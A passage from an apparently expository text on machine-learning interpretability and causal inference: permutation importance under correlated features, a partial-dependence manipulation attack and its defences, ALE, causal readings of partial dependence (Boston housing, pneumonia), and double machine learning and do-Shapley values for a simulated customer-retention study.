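y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and all are independent except x1 and x2, which have correlation ρ. The researchers varied ρ, fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear regressions to 2,000 cases at a time, and averaged the importance ranks over 50 simulated datasets.

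With ρ = 0, all the models ranked the features correctly. With ρ = 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly. For a least-squares fit with coefficient β, a feature's expected importance is 2β² times the sum of its squared deviations from its mean, so it does not depend on the feature's correlation with other features.

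Hooker and Mentch then lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the sample size. In small samples, even a weak correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than x3, x4 and x5. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With a strong correlation, the average rank of x1 and x2 stayed at 5 or above, counting from the least important, even with 5,000 cases. The correct average is 4, since they share ranks 3 to 5 with x8.

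A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise, x2 is irrelevant, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Near the data, a random forest correctly learns that only x1 matters. But almost no cases have a high x1 and a low x2. Each tree has to group that region with nearby training cases, which have either both values high or both low. Some trees use one group and some the other, so the forest's output there changes with x2 as well as x1. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into such regions, which makes x2 appear important. Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it.

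The size of the problem depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature simulation and again found inflated importance for random forests, but not for neural networks. The networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, so they had probably learned the linear formula well enough to predict correctly where they had no data.

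On the Boston housing data (506 records), a linear regression with interaction terms extrapolated worst, although it was the most accurate of the three models tested. For one house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, which the model predicted at 6.0, the property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448 because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000. Extrapolation affected the random forest much less, because it averages outcomes from its training data and so can't predict a value outside their range. Good accuracy on held-out cases doesn't protect against extrapolation errors, because those cases come from the same region as the training data.

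### A flat plot that hides a difference

A developer can also exploit extrapolation deliberately. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, alter a model so that its partial dependence plot takes a chosen shape while most real predictions stay the same. They first train a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones in which every feature varies independently. Where the classifier labels a case as real, the altered model returns the original output. Elsewhere it returns a compensating value:

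γ = (target − (1 − λ)·ρ̂) / λ

Here the target is the height the plot should have at a given feature value, λ is the share of the plot's queries that the classifier labels as artificial, and ρ̂ is the average original output over the other queries.

We can work through the attack on f = x1 + 3·x2 when the inputs always agree. The original plot for x1 rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and we want a flat line at 2. With x1 set to 1, half of the queries are real cases with output 4, so the compensating value for (1, 0) is (2 − 0.5 × 4) / 0.5 = 0. With x1 set to 0, the real cases have output 0, so the value for (0, 1) is (2 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. The altered model returns 4 whenever x2 is 1 and 0 whenever x2 is 0, so it equals 4·x2.

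The flat plot therefore correctly shows that editing x1 has no effect, because the altered model doesn't use x1. But its output for every real case is the same as the original model's. If x1 records an applicant's sex and x2 is a perfect proxy for it, one sex still always gets 4 and the other always gets 0, so a reader who takes the plot as evidence that the model treats men and women alike will be wrong.

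Xin and colleagues tested the attack on two real datasets. One contains 99,918 French car insurance records, and a boosted-tree model used 14 features to predict the number of claims. The other, COMPAS, covers about 5,850 people screened in Florida in 2013 and 2014, and a neural network predicted who would reoffend within two years. They tried to flatten the plots for driver's age and vehicle value in the first dataset, and for age and race in the second. They report that the attack hid the original patterns on held-out data while leaving almost all of the predictions unchanged. Labelling more cases as artificial makes the plot easier to control but changes more real predictions.

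In the insurance data, age has a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver has held a licence, but the attack doesn't need such a strong link. In a simulation with six features and correlations of only 0.3, it flattened the plot for a feature with a real effect and aimed for a slope of 2 for a feature with no effect. On average, 92.09% of predictions kept their original values. Weak correlation makes the attack less clean, though, because the remaining predictions changed and the manipulated plots were visibly curved.

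These results matter for regulation because US insurance supervisors, in their guidance, expect insurers that use tree-based models to supply plots relating each predictor to the target. One defence is an *individual conditional expectation* plot, which shows a separate curve for every case instead of only the average. In the COMPAS data, showing all the curves revealed the attack, but the 10th and 90th percentile curves mostly did not. If auditors can read the code, inspecting it is a simpler defence, since the attack relies on nobody doing so.

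Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model doesn't discriminate. The advice is sound even when nobody is trying to deceive, because ordinary training on inputs that always match could also have produced 4·x2.

### Shuffling among similar cases

In 2008, Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed *conditional permutation* for random forests. It shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the features correlated with it. This keeps the shuffled cases close to real ones, but it changes the estimand.

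In the two-input example, it means shuffling x1 separately among the cases with x2 = 1 and those with x2 = 0, and likewise for x2. If the true outcome equals f, the mean squared error rises as follows:

| Inputs agree in | x1, ordinary | x1, conditional | x2, ordinary | x2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 0.5 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 2.88 |
| 99% of cases | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| All cases | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

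Conditional importance falls even though the formula is the same in every row, because it measures only how much the output varies once the other features are known. A feature that the others almost determine then varies little. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) gives the general result for a linear model in which two standard normal features have correlation ρ. The remaining variance is β²(1 − ρ²), which is 19% of β² when ρ = 0.9.

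This can reverse a ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional values for the ten-feature simulation. The value for x1 is 0.1667 when x1 is independent of x2, but 0.0332 when ρ = 0.9. The second value is below the 0.0438 for x7, even though x7's coefficient is half the size of x1's.

Refitting the model also lowers the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch compared conditional importance with refitting the model after removing a feature, shuffling it, or replacing it with conditionally simulated values. All four methods gave similar rankings, and all gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated, because the model can use either in place of the other. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low after shuffling and refitting. The original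 forest may still have relied heavily on temperature, since a refitted forest can recover much of the same information from the season or month.

Refitting a model without a feature measures what that feature adds to prediction when the learning algorithm can adapt to its absence. This is useful for deciding which measurements to collect, but not very useful for understanding how an existing model uses an input. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features in pairs and refitting. Analysts can also keep the features and reweight the training data to make them less correlated.

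Conditional permutation is also hard because it requires knowing how a feature is distributed given all the others. With many correlated features, groups of similar cases become too small to shuffle, and widening the groups makes the model extrapolate again. Borgonovo and colleagues instead convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and convert the result back. They prove that this method is exact if the features follow a Gaussian copula, which links variables through an underlying normal distribution.

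On the Boston data, their method cut the importance of one zoning variable in the linear regression from about 220 to 0.72. A related method based on *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, gave 54. Both figures are far below the original, but they differ by a factor of 75, so the measured importance depends heavily on the choice of conditional model.

### A test for extrapolation

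Conditional permutation is slow on large datasets, so *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test of whether ordinary permutation is safe for a given random forest. A tree makes its prediction for a new case from the training cases in the same leaf, or final group. TRIP measures the average distance between a shuffled case and those training cases. This distance should be large when the forest extrapolates.

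Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so the analyst adds a random feature before training as a baseline. The analyst compares the distances after shuffling the feature of interest with those after shuffling the baseline. To get a p-value, the analyst randomly swaps the two labels within each pair of distances many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

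When two of the eight features were correlated, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also detected dependence between two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Features with a correlation of only 0.25 mostly had p-values between about 0.3 and 0.75, consistent with the slight inflation of their importance.

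TRIP works poorly with many features because the distances between cases become too similar. When Foote and Krizanc increased the number of features from 10 to 250, with at most 150 cases, the p-values for dependent features rose with every distance measure they used. They work around this by first combining features into a few components. For prostate cancer data with 630 genes, they used seven components, and the test gave only weak signs of which components were unreliable.

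They judge the test by whether it flags features whose ordinary importance exceeds their conditional importance. Extrapolation error is not the only cause of that gap, which also appears in the table above for a formula that is exactly right everywhere. In one of their simulations, ordinary permutation ranked two independent features last and conditional permutation ranked them first, although every feature had the same coefficient. A low p-value is good evidence that permutation queries the forest far from its data, but it does not show that the analyst needs the conditional score.

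### Short steps near the data

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced as a plot in 2020, avoid long-distance extrapolation without giving up the effect of the input on the output. The analyst divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, the model is run with the feature at the lower end and again at the upper end, with all other features unchanged. The average differences, added up from left to right, form the curve:

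ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz, from the lowest value of the feature to x

The conditional average determines only the points at which the slopes are evaluated. Each slope still measures the model's response to a change in x_j alone, so the curve doesn't include a correlated feature's effect.

Zhu and Apley measure the importance of a feature's main effect by the variance of this curve. In a linear model with standardised features, this importance is β², however correlated the features are. Averaging can hide interactions. In their example f = x1 + x2 + 2(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5), with independent inputs between 0 and 1, the slope for x1 is 2·x2, which ranges from 0 to 2 but averages 1. So they also join the individual differences into many separate curves and take the variance across all of them. They prove that this total importance is never smaller than the main effect's importance, and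 equals it only if the feature has no interactions.

Sorting the differences by size puts all the smallest on one curve and all the largest on another, which makes random noise in jagged models such as forests look like an interaction. A second version reduces this problem by joining differences from cases with similar values of the other features.

Zhu and Apley report that their rankings closely match those from ordinary permutation and marginal Shapley values when the model extrapolates well, and agree better with the known answer when it extrapolates badly. They also report that their method takes far less computing time.

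Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler importance scores based on ALE in the ten-feature simulation. One ranked the features poorly, and the other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as x3, x4 and x5, despite the correlation of 0.9. Equal importance is the right answer for someone who wants to know how strongly each input affects the output, since all five coefficients are 1, but Borgonovo and colleagues count it as a departure from the correct conditional values.

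ALE works best when a feature can change in small steps. A binary input has only one step, from 0 to 1, so ALE has to query the same mixed combinations as permutation does. If two continuous inputs are exact copies, changing one by even a small step creates a combination that never occurs in the data.

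## Air pollution and Boston house prices: partial dependence as covariate adjustment

Even without any extrapolation error, a partial dependence plot describes only the model's output. Zhao and Hastie asked when the same curve also gives the effect of the feature on the real outcome. Jerome Friedman introduced these plots in 2001 as a way to display complex models. With g for the model and Z for all the features other than X, the height of the curve at x is

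PD(x) = Σ_z g(x, z) · P(Z = z)

Pearl's 1993 adjustment formula is the same expression with E[Y | X = x, Z = z] in place of g(x, z). A model trained to predict Y usually approximates that conditional average. The curve therefore estimates E[Y | do(X = x)] if the model is close to the true average and Z satisfies the back-door criterion. An analyst can check the model's accuracy on new cases, but no measure of accuracy can confirm the back-door criterion, because it concerns causes in the world.

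Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading requires a good predictive model, enough domain knowledge to draw a causal diagram and check the back-door criterion, and suitable plots, such as partial dependence and individual conditional expectation plots. Even then, they treat the result as a hypothesis, not a substitute for a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. A model that predicts well can still give an inaccurate partial dependence curve, because its errors carry over directly into the averaged predictions. Double machine learning reduces the resulting bias.

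### Pollution and prices in 506 areas

The Boston housing data come from Harrison and Rubinfeld's *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air* (1978). They wanted to know how much people would pay for cleaner air. For 506 census tracts in and around Boston in 1970, they regressed the logarithm of the median house value on the square of the nitrogen oxide concentration and 12 other variables. With every variable at its average, one extra part per hundred million of nitrogen oxides was associated with a median value $1,613 lower. Squaring the concentration gave the best fit, but they had little confidence in the precise exponent.

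Zhao and Hastie fitted three more flexible models: a random forest, gradient boosting (which adds small trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and Bayesian additive regression trees (which also give uncertainty intervals). To interpret the curves causally, they assumed that pollution does not cause any other predictor and that the other predictors block every back-door path. They found the first assumption reasonable because pollution is more likely to be an effect of the other variables, but they called all such assumptions their own subjective judgement.

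The curves suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, where they drop. The Bayesian model's curve looks odd between 0.6 and 0.7. In the random forest, the curves for individual tracts all drop at about the same point and have similar shapes, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the other features. Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that prices vary smoothly with air quality, which a threshold would contradict. Zhao and Hastie say that the drop may be causal or may come from residual confounding, with pollution a proxy for something else.

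The way the data were assembled is another reason for caution. According to *Revisiting the Boston data set* (Bivand, 2017), the pollution figures came from a simulation of emissions and weather, calibrated to monitoring stations. The simulation gave one value for each of 96 zones, and Harrison and Rubinfeld assigned that value to every tract in the zone. Because neighbouring tracts share a value, it also identifies a part of the city, so a tree that splits at 0.67 may be separating districts that differ in unrecorded ways. House prices are also missing or unreliable for many tracts in central Boston, where pollution was highest.

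Bivand repeated the linear regression with zones instead of tracts as the unit. The estimated value of removing one part per hundred million rose from $1,254 to $2,118. Across 16 combinations of unit, weighting and treatment of neighbouring areas, the estimate ranged from −$150 to $6,693. These figures show how much the apparent effect of pollution depends on choices that neither predictive accuracy nor a causal diagram would settle, though they are not estimates of the threshold.

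### When "all other features" is the wrong adjustment set

A partial dependence plot adjusts for every other feature in the model, including any that the back-door criterion excludes. In one of Zhao and Hastie's two diagrams of this problem, X1 affects the outcome Y partly through X2, and the only back-door path is X1 ← X3 ← X4 → Y. Adjusting for either X3 or X4 removes the confounding, but the plot also holds the mediator X2 fixed, so it omits the part of the effect that passes through X2.

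In the other diagram, X4 is both a confounder and a collider, so the adjustment set must also include X3 or X5. The plot also adjusts for X2, a common effect of X1 and Y, which distorts the estimate even though the remaining features block every back-door path.

A small linear example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose that

- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = X1 + Y + noise

where X1 and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Raising X1 by 1 raises Y by 1. But the best prediction of Y from both variables is X2/2, so the partial dependence plot for X1 is flat. If X1 had no effect and Y were pure noise, the best prediction would be (X2 − X1)/2, and the plot would slope downwards. In both versions, including X2 halves the variance of the prediction error. An analyst who chose features for accuracy would therefore keep the one that ruins the causal estimate.

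The percentage of lower-status residents in the Boston data may be a feature of this kind. If better-off households avoid polluted areas, pollution affects this percentage, contrary to Zhao and Hastie's assumption. House prices also affect who can afford to live in an area. The percentage would then be both a mediator and a common effect of pollution and price. Leaving it out might not help, because factories and highways may have been built in areas where poorer people already lived, which would make the percentage a confounder too. These roles can't be separated using a single column of data, but they might be using records of how each area changed over time.

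Partial dependence is easiest to defend for a feature that comes last in the causal order. Zhao and Hastie give the example of headlines in 39,797 online news articles. A headline's emotional tone is usually decided near the end of the publication process, so they treat the other variables as potential confounders. Tone is associated with differences of up to 30% in how often people share an article, but the partial dependence plot shows an effect of no more than 10%.

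A district's distance from Boston's employment centres needs different treatment, because Zhao and Hastie assume that none of the other variables affects it. The raw association between distance and price therefore gives the total effect of distance, and houses farther out cost more. With the other features held fixed, the random forest's curves show the opposite, with higher prices closer in, mainly at very short distances. Both results can be correct, because a central location may be attractive in itself but bring more crime, which lowers prices.

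Estimating the direct effect also requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both a mediator, such as crime, and the outcome. If one does, holding the mediator fixed opens a new path between distance and price, an error known as post-treatment bias. The back-door criterion does not cover this case because it excludes mediators. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) gives a condition under which a linear regression coefficient keeps a causal meaning even when the regression includes mediators.

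### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the pneumonia example, the mediator that made asthma look protective was missing from the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the example, which comes from a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project tested models that predicted which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. A system that learned simple rules revealed the asthma pattern. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients because the networks had surely learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained.

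Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted a model that adds up one curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest, and its curves were easy to inspect. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk.

Doctors found the pattern believable. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, and they probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. This explanation rests on medical judgement, since the 46 features do not include patients' treatment.

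Adjusting for the other 45 features therefore leaves the effect of treatment in the estimate. The risk that matters for admission is the risk without hospital care. Recording the treatment would not have been enough to estimate it, because too few patients with asthma went without aggressive care (a failure of overlap).

Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The corrected value comes from medical knowledge rather than from the data. Retraining the model without the asthma column could be less safe, because the model might learn the same pattern from correlated features such as wheezing. The model also predicts a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains those patterns too.

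### Plots for total, direct and indirect effects

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, require the analyst to choose which effect to plot. The analyst supplies a structural model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another. For *total* dependence, the method sets the chosen feature to a new value in each case, uses the equations to calculate how the other features would respond, and runs the predictive model on the result. The curve shows the average prediction over all cases at each new value. For *direct* dependence, the method changes only the chosen feature and leaves the others at their original values. For *indirect* dependence, it changes the other features as the equations dictate but leaves the chosen feature at its original value.

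In their main example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salaries S:

- F = 2P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Raising P from 0.5 to 1 increases F by 1.75. The indirect effect on salary is therefore +1.75, the direct effect is −0.75, and the total effect is +1.

Returning every affected feature to its original value leaves only one input changed, as in a partial dependence plot. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence and direct dependence are identical for any model and any causal diagram. A partial dependence plot therefore always has a causal meaning for the model's output. In the salary example, a random forest's direct curve rises with parents' income although the true direct effect is negative, probably because income nearly determines funding, so the forest has few cases from which to separate their effects.

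The choice of effect can also reverse a result on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements from human cells to predict the level of one protein from the levels of other molecules. As the level of the protein PKA increased, the prediction fell if the other molecules were held fixed, but rose if the molecules that PKA affects could respond.

The method needs correct equations for the chosen feature and everything it affects except the outcome, because the predictive model takes the outcome's place. Wrong equations can produce misleading plots, so Loftus and colleagues suggest showing the range of curves from several plausible structural models. A total dependence plot for pollution in Boston would need, among other things, an equation for how pollution changes who lives in an area.

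### Direct causes without a full diagram

Analysts rarely know the full causal diagram and usually can't learn it from data alone. In *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) instead learn only the part of the diagram next to the outcome. If the outcome doesn't cause any of the features, every variable directly connected to it must be one of its causes, so the directions of those arrows are known.

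Their *explanatory causal effect* is the change in the probability of the outcome when someone switches one binary feature from 0 to 1 and sets all the others to fixed values. For a direct cause, it equals

P(Y = 1 | X = 1, other direct causes) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, other direct causes)

and for every other feature it is zero. Averaging this difference over the population gives the adjustment formula, with the other direct causes as the adjustment set.

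Li and colleagues assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables, and that the independences in the data match those in the diagram (faithfulness). They apply the method to a model's predictions, treating the model's inputs as potential causes, so none of the features is an effect of the prediction. Faithfulness can still fail, for example when two inputs are always equal or when inputs matter only in combination. Li and colleagues partly address such interactions by also testing combinations of features. But for someone who can run the model, changing its inputs is a more direct way to find out which ones it uses.

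Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out conditions under which an analyst can learn about the real outcome by changing a model's inputs. Their basic result, which assumes that no variable is missing, is that only direct causes have a non-zero average effect on the prediction. If some direct causes are hidden, but each has a recorded cause or a recorded effect, that recorded feature acts as a stand-in and also has a non-zero average effect on the prediction. Pollution in Boston could be such a stand-in. If heavy traffic lowers house prices through noise and also raises pollution, pollution will affect the model's predictions even if buyers don't care about air quality.

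Hidden causes can also give non-zero scores to features that are neither direct causes nor stand-ins. Cheng and colleagues show that an analyst can remove some of these features by discarding those that are independent of the outcome on their own. The features that remain are linked to the outcome by hidden common causes through a recorded collider. If a hidden direct cause has no recorded cause or effect, they do not recommend a causal reading.

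They tested these results on simulated data from random diagrams with 40 to 80 variables. Agreement between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero scores was 93% to 99% with no hidden variables, and 84% to 99% when the hidden causes had recorded stand-ins. It fell to about 70% with six hidden causes without stand-ins. Their printed formula for agreement can never give less than 100%, so they presumably report the share of true causes that the method found. That measure would not count false positives, the main risk their theory identifies.

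Another of their experiments shows that high accuracy does not guarantee a faithful model. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated car insurance data to predict the cost of damage to a driver's own car. Both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six highest-scoring features were all indicators of true direct causes, namely damage to the car and theft. In the random forest, indicators of accident severity ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of theft, although severity was not a direct cause.

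## Customer retention: estimating effects on real outcomes with doubly robust methods

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effects and can compare every explanation with them, which is impossible for the Boston house prices because nobody knows the true effect of pollution on them. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that sells subscriptions. They generated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting model, to predict who would renew. The model's eight features were the regional economy, the time since the last product upgrade, sales calls, all interactions with the customer, the discount offered, monthly usage, ad spending aimed at the customer, and bugs reported. How much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer encounters also affect renewal,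 but the model's data lacked both variables.

In the simulation, the log-odds of renewal are 7 times the following sum, plus a constant and some noise:

0.18·need + 0.08·usage + 0.1·economy + 0.05·discount + 0.005·calls + 0.015·interactions + 0.1/(upgrade/4 + 0.25) − 0.0025·bugs faced

Ad spending and bugs reported don't appear in the sum or influence anything that does, so changing them would not change any renewals. Yet by SHAP values, discount, ad spending and bugs reported were the model's three most important features. This is no problem if the goal is only to forecast revenue, since customers who report more bugs do renew more often. But a team that wanted to raise the renewal rate might cut discounts, buy more ads and stop fixing bugs.

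| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the model's SHAP values | Reason for any mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Close to the true effect | None |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Interactions get part of the credit |
| Ad spending | None | Positive | Observed confounding by usage and last upgrade |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Unobserved confounding by need |
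| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Unobserved confounding, mainly by need |

### Why some attributions match and others don't

The economy is independent of all the other causes of renewal, so its observational difference equals its interventional effect without adjustment. Few features in real data are this independent unless someone has randomised them.

Ad spending is a redundant feature because the company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or upgraded recently, and both of these raise renewal. XGBoost favours simple models, so it may use ad spending, which summarises these two causes, in place of the causes themselves. The SHAP values describe the model correctly, because raising the ad spending input does raise the prediction, but they are wrong as estimates of what more advertising would achieve.

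Sales calls are redundant for a different reason. One extra call adds 0.005 to the sum directly, 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Interactions are therefore a mediator, and a model that includes them splits the effect between two features. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This works because nothing else in the simulation affects how many calls a customer gets.

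The effect of discounts is harder to estimate because the sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Roughly a third of the variation in discounts comes from differences in how much customers need the product. Raising need by one unit, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal, while raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175. The negative association that need creates between discounts and renewal therefore hides the discount's positive effect. Need also explains the pattern for bugs, because customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs and report more of those they encounter.

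Dillon and colleagues also drew a chart that groups features by how much of their information about renewal they share. It correctly shows ad spending as redundant with usage and last upgrade. But discounts and bugs reported look fairly independent of the other features, so the chart doesn't reveal the problem with need. Recognising that problem requires knowing how the sales staff set discounts.

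### Regressing residuals on residuals

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one feature while adjusting for the others. For a numerical feature such as ad spending, it has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from the covariates, and subtract the predictions from the actual values.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the same covariates, and subtract those predictions too.
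3. Regress the outcome residuals on the feature residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

The feature residuals are the part of the feature that the covariates do not account for. If the covariates include every confounder, this part has no common cause with the outcome, so any association between the feature and outcome residuals is an effect of the feature.

We can check this on the two-input example. Suppose x1 + 3·x2 is a real outcome, a background factor causes both inputs, and they agree in 80% of cases.

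| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Predicted x1 | Residual of x1 | Outcome | Predicted outcome | Residual of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The two residuals are equal in every row, so the slope is 1, the true effect of x1. If the effect differed between cases, the slope would be a weighted average of the effects, with most weight on cases whose feature value is hard to predict.

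In practice both predictions contain errors. Residualising the feature as well as the outcome makes the estimate much less sensitive to these errors. A cruder method subtracts an estimate of x2's contribution from the outcome and regresses the remainder on x1. If the estimated contribution is 2.4·x2 instead of 3·x2, the slope is 1.36. Halving the error, with an estimate of 2.7·x2, halves the bias and gives a slope of 1.18.

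For the residual method, let b be the error in predicting x1 and a the error in predicting the outcome. The correct residuals of x1 have a variance of 0.16, and the slope in a large sample is

(0.16 + average of a·b) / (0.16 + average of b²)

Suppose step 1 predicts 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and step 2 predicts 3.5 and 0.5 instead of 3.8 and 0.2. The slope is then 0.76. Halving all four errors brings it to 0.94, which reduces the bias to about a quarter of its previous size. The bias shrinks faster than the errors because they enter the estimate only as squares or as products of two errors. Statisticians call this property *orthogonality*. The doubly robust formula for features with two values is orthogonal too.

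The method also uses *cross-fitting*. A flexible model partly fits the noise in its training data, so its residuals on those cases are too small. If it fitted every customer's ad spending exactly, the residuals would all be zero and step 3 could not estimate the effect. The analyst therefore splits the data, trains the auxiliary models on one part, computes residuals on the other, then swaps the parts and combines the results. Without this split, the theory holds only if the flexibility of the auxiliary models is restricted.

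### Ad spending and discounts under double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning to estimate the effect of ad spending, adjusting for the other seven features. The estimate was not distinguishable from zero (P = 0.85), which is the correct conclusion. Adjusting for all seven was safe because ad spending depends only on usage, the last upgrade and chance, and does not affect any other variable.

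The high P-value is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, and we know that the effect is zero only because we can read the code. In the code, ad spending is usage multiplied by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, plus fixed amounts for recent upgrades. Among customers with a usage of 0.5 and the same last upgrade, ad spending varies by at most 0.045, while across all customers it ranges from near 0 to almost 3. Overlap is therefore very thin, and a test that relied on this small variation could easily miss a real effect.

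The same method estimated a large negative effect for discounts. The seven covariates do not include need, so the discount residuals still contain the part that reflects the sales staff's judgement, and the renewal residuals still contain the effect of need. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. The estimate for bugs reported has the same problem.

The direct remedy is to measure need, or something closely related to it. Otherwise, Dillon and colleagues recommend some form of randomisation. The company could offer discounts at random. If that is impossible, it could randomly encourage some customers to take up an offer and use the encouragement as an instrument. It could also compare customers just above and just below a cut-off for getting a discount.

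They also suggest that adjusting for a doubtful feature is generally safer than leaving it out, because adjusting wrongly tends to hide or split effects, while wrongly leaving a feature out tends to create false ones. This is reasonable if the feature could only be a confounder or a mediator, but it fails for colliders such as the blood glucose reading.

### Dividing a real outcome among its causes

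Double machine learning gives one effect at a time. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, instead divide the joint effect of all the features among them. Their do-Shapley values use the standard Shapley formula with

V(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

This is the average outcome if someone set the features in S to the values they have in the case of interest. Heskes and colleagues used the same formula for a model's output. Here, Y can instead be a real outcome, such as renewal, which nobody can compute for an arbitrary combination of features, so the analyst has to estimate every V(S) from data.

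Jung and colleagues justify the formula with four axioms, measuring outcomes from their overall average:

- *Perfect assignment*: the values add up to the expected outcome when someone sets all the features.
- *Causal irrelevance*: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whichever other features are also set.
- *Causal symmetry*: two features get equal values if setting either one has the same effect on the outcome, whichever other features are also set.
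- *Causal approximation*: for every set of features, the sum of their values approximates V(S), in the sense of minimising a weighted sum of squared errors.

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. The importance of this result depends on whether one accepts the axioms, and symmetry is open to dispute. Suppose x1 causes x2, x2 causes the outcome, and x2 always equals x1 unless someone intervenes. Setting either variable to 1 has the same effect, so they share the credit equally. An analyst looking for the origin of a change might want to give all the credit to x1. In 2020, Janzing and colleagues proposed a measure called the intrinsic causal contribution. It counts only what a variable adds beyond what it inherits from its causes, and it violates the symmetry axiom.

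Even perfect assignment would explain only the expected outcome. If a customer leaves despite an 80% chance of renewing, the do-Shapley values explain the 80%. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) shows how to assign the difference between the actual and expected outcomes to noise. This result requires that no hidden cause affect both a feature and the outcome. It also requires additive noise, so it does not directly fit a yes-or-no outcome such as renewal.

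### When the data determine do-Shapley values

A causal effect is *identifiable* if the causal diagram and the distribution of the recorded data together determine it. Do-Shapley values require an identifiable effect for every set of features, and eight features have 256 sets. Jung and colleagues give a condition on the diagram that guarantees this for all sets. Two recorded variables are linked if they share a hidden common cause, and the values are identifiable if no feature is connected, through a chain of such links, to a variable it directly affects. A computer can check this condition quickly, even for large diagrams.

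The formula for V(S) is simple in two special cases. If there are no hidden common causes at all, it is

V(S) = Σ E[Y | X = x] · Π P(x_i | all earlier features)

Here the product is over the features outside S, the sum is over their possible values, and the features are in causal order. If the features do not affect one another and none shares a hidden cause with the outcome, the product becomes the ordinary joint distribution of the features outside S. V(S) is then the marginal expectation of the true regression, so marginal Shapley values computed from that regression are do-Shapley values for the outcome.

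In the retention data, need is a hidden common cause of discount and renewal, and discount directly affects renewal, so the condition fails. Jung and colleagues use the same company as their example but include need as a recorded feature, which removes this obstacle. The problem remains unsolved for the original simulation, where need is missing.

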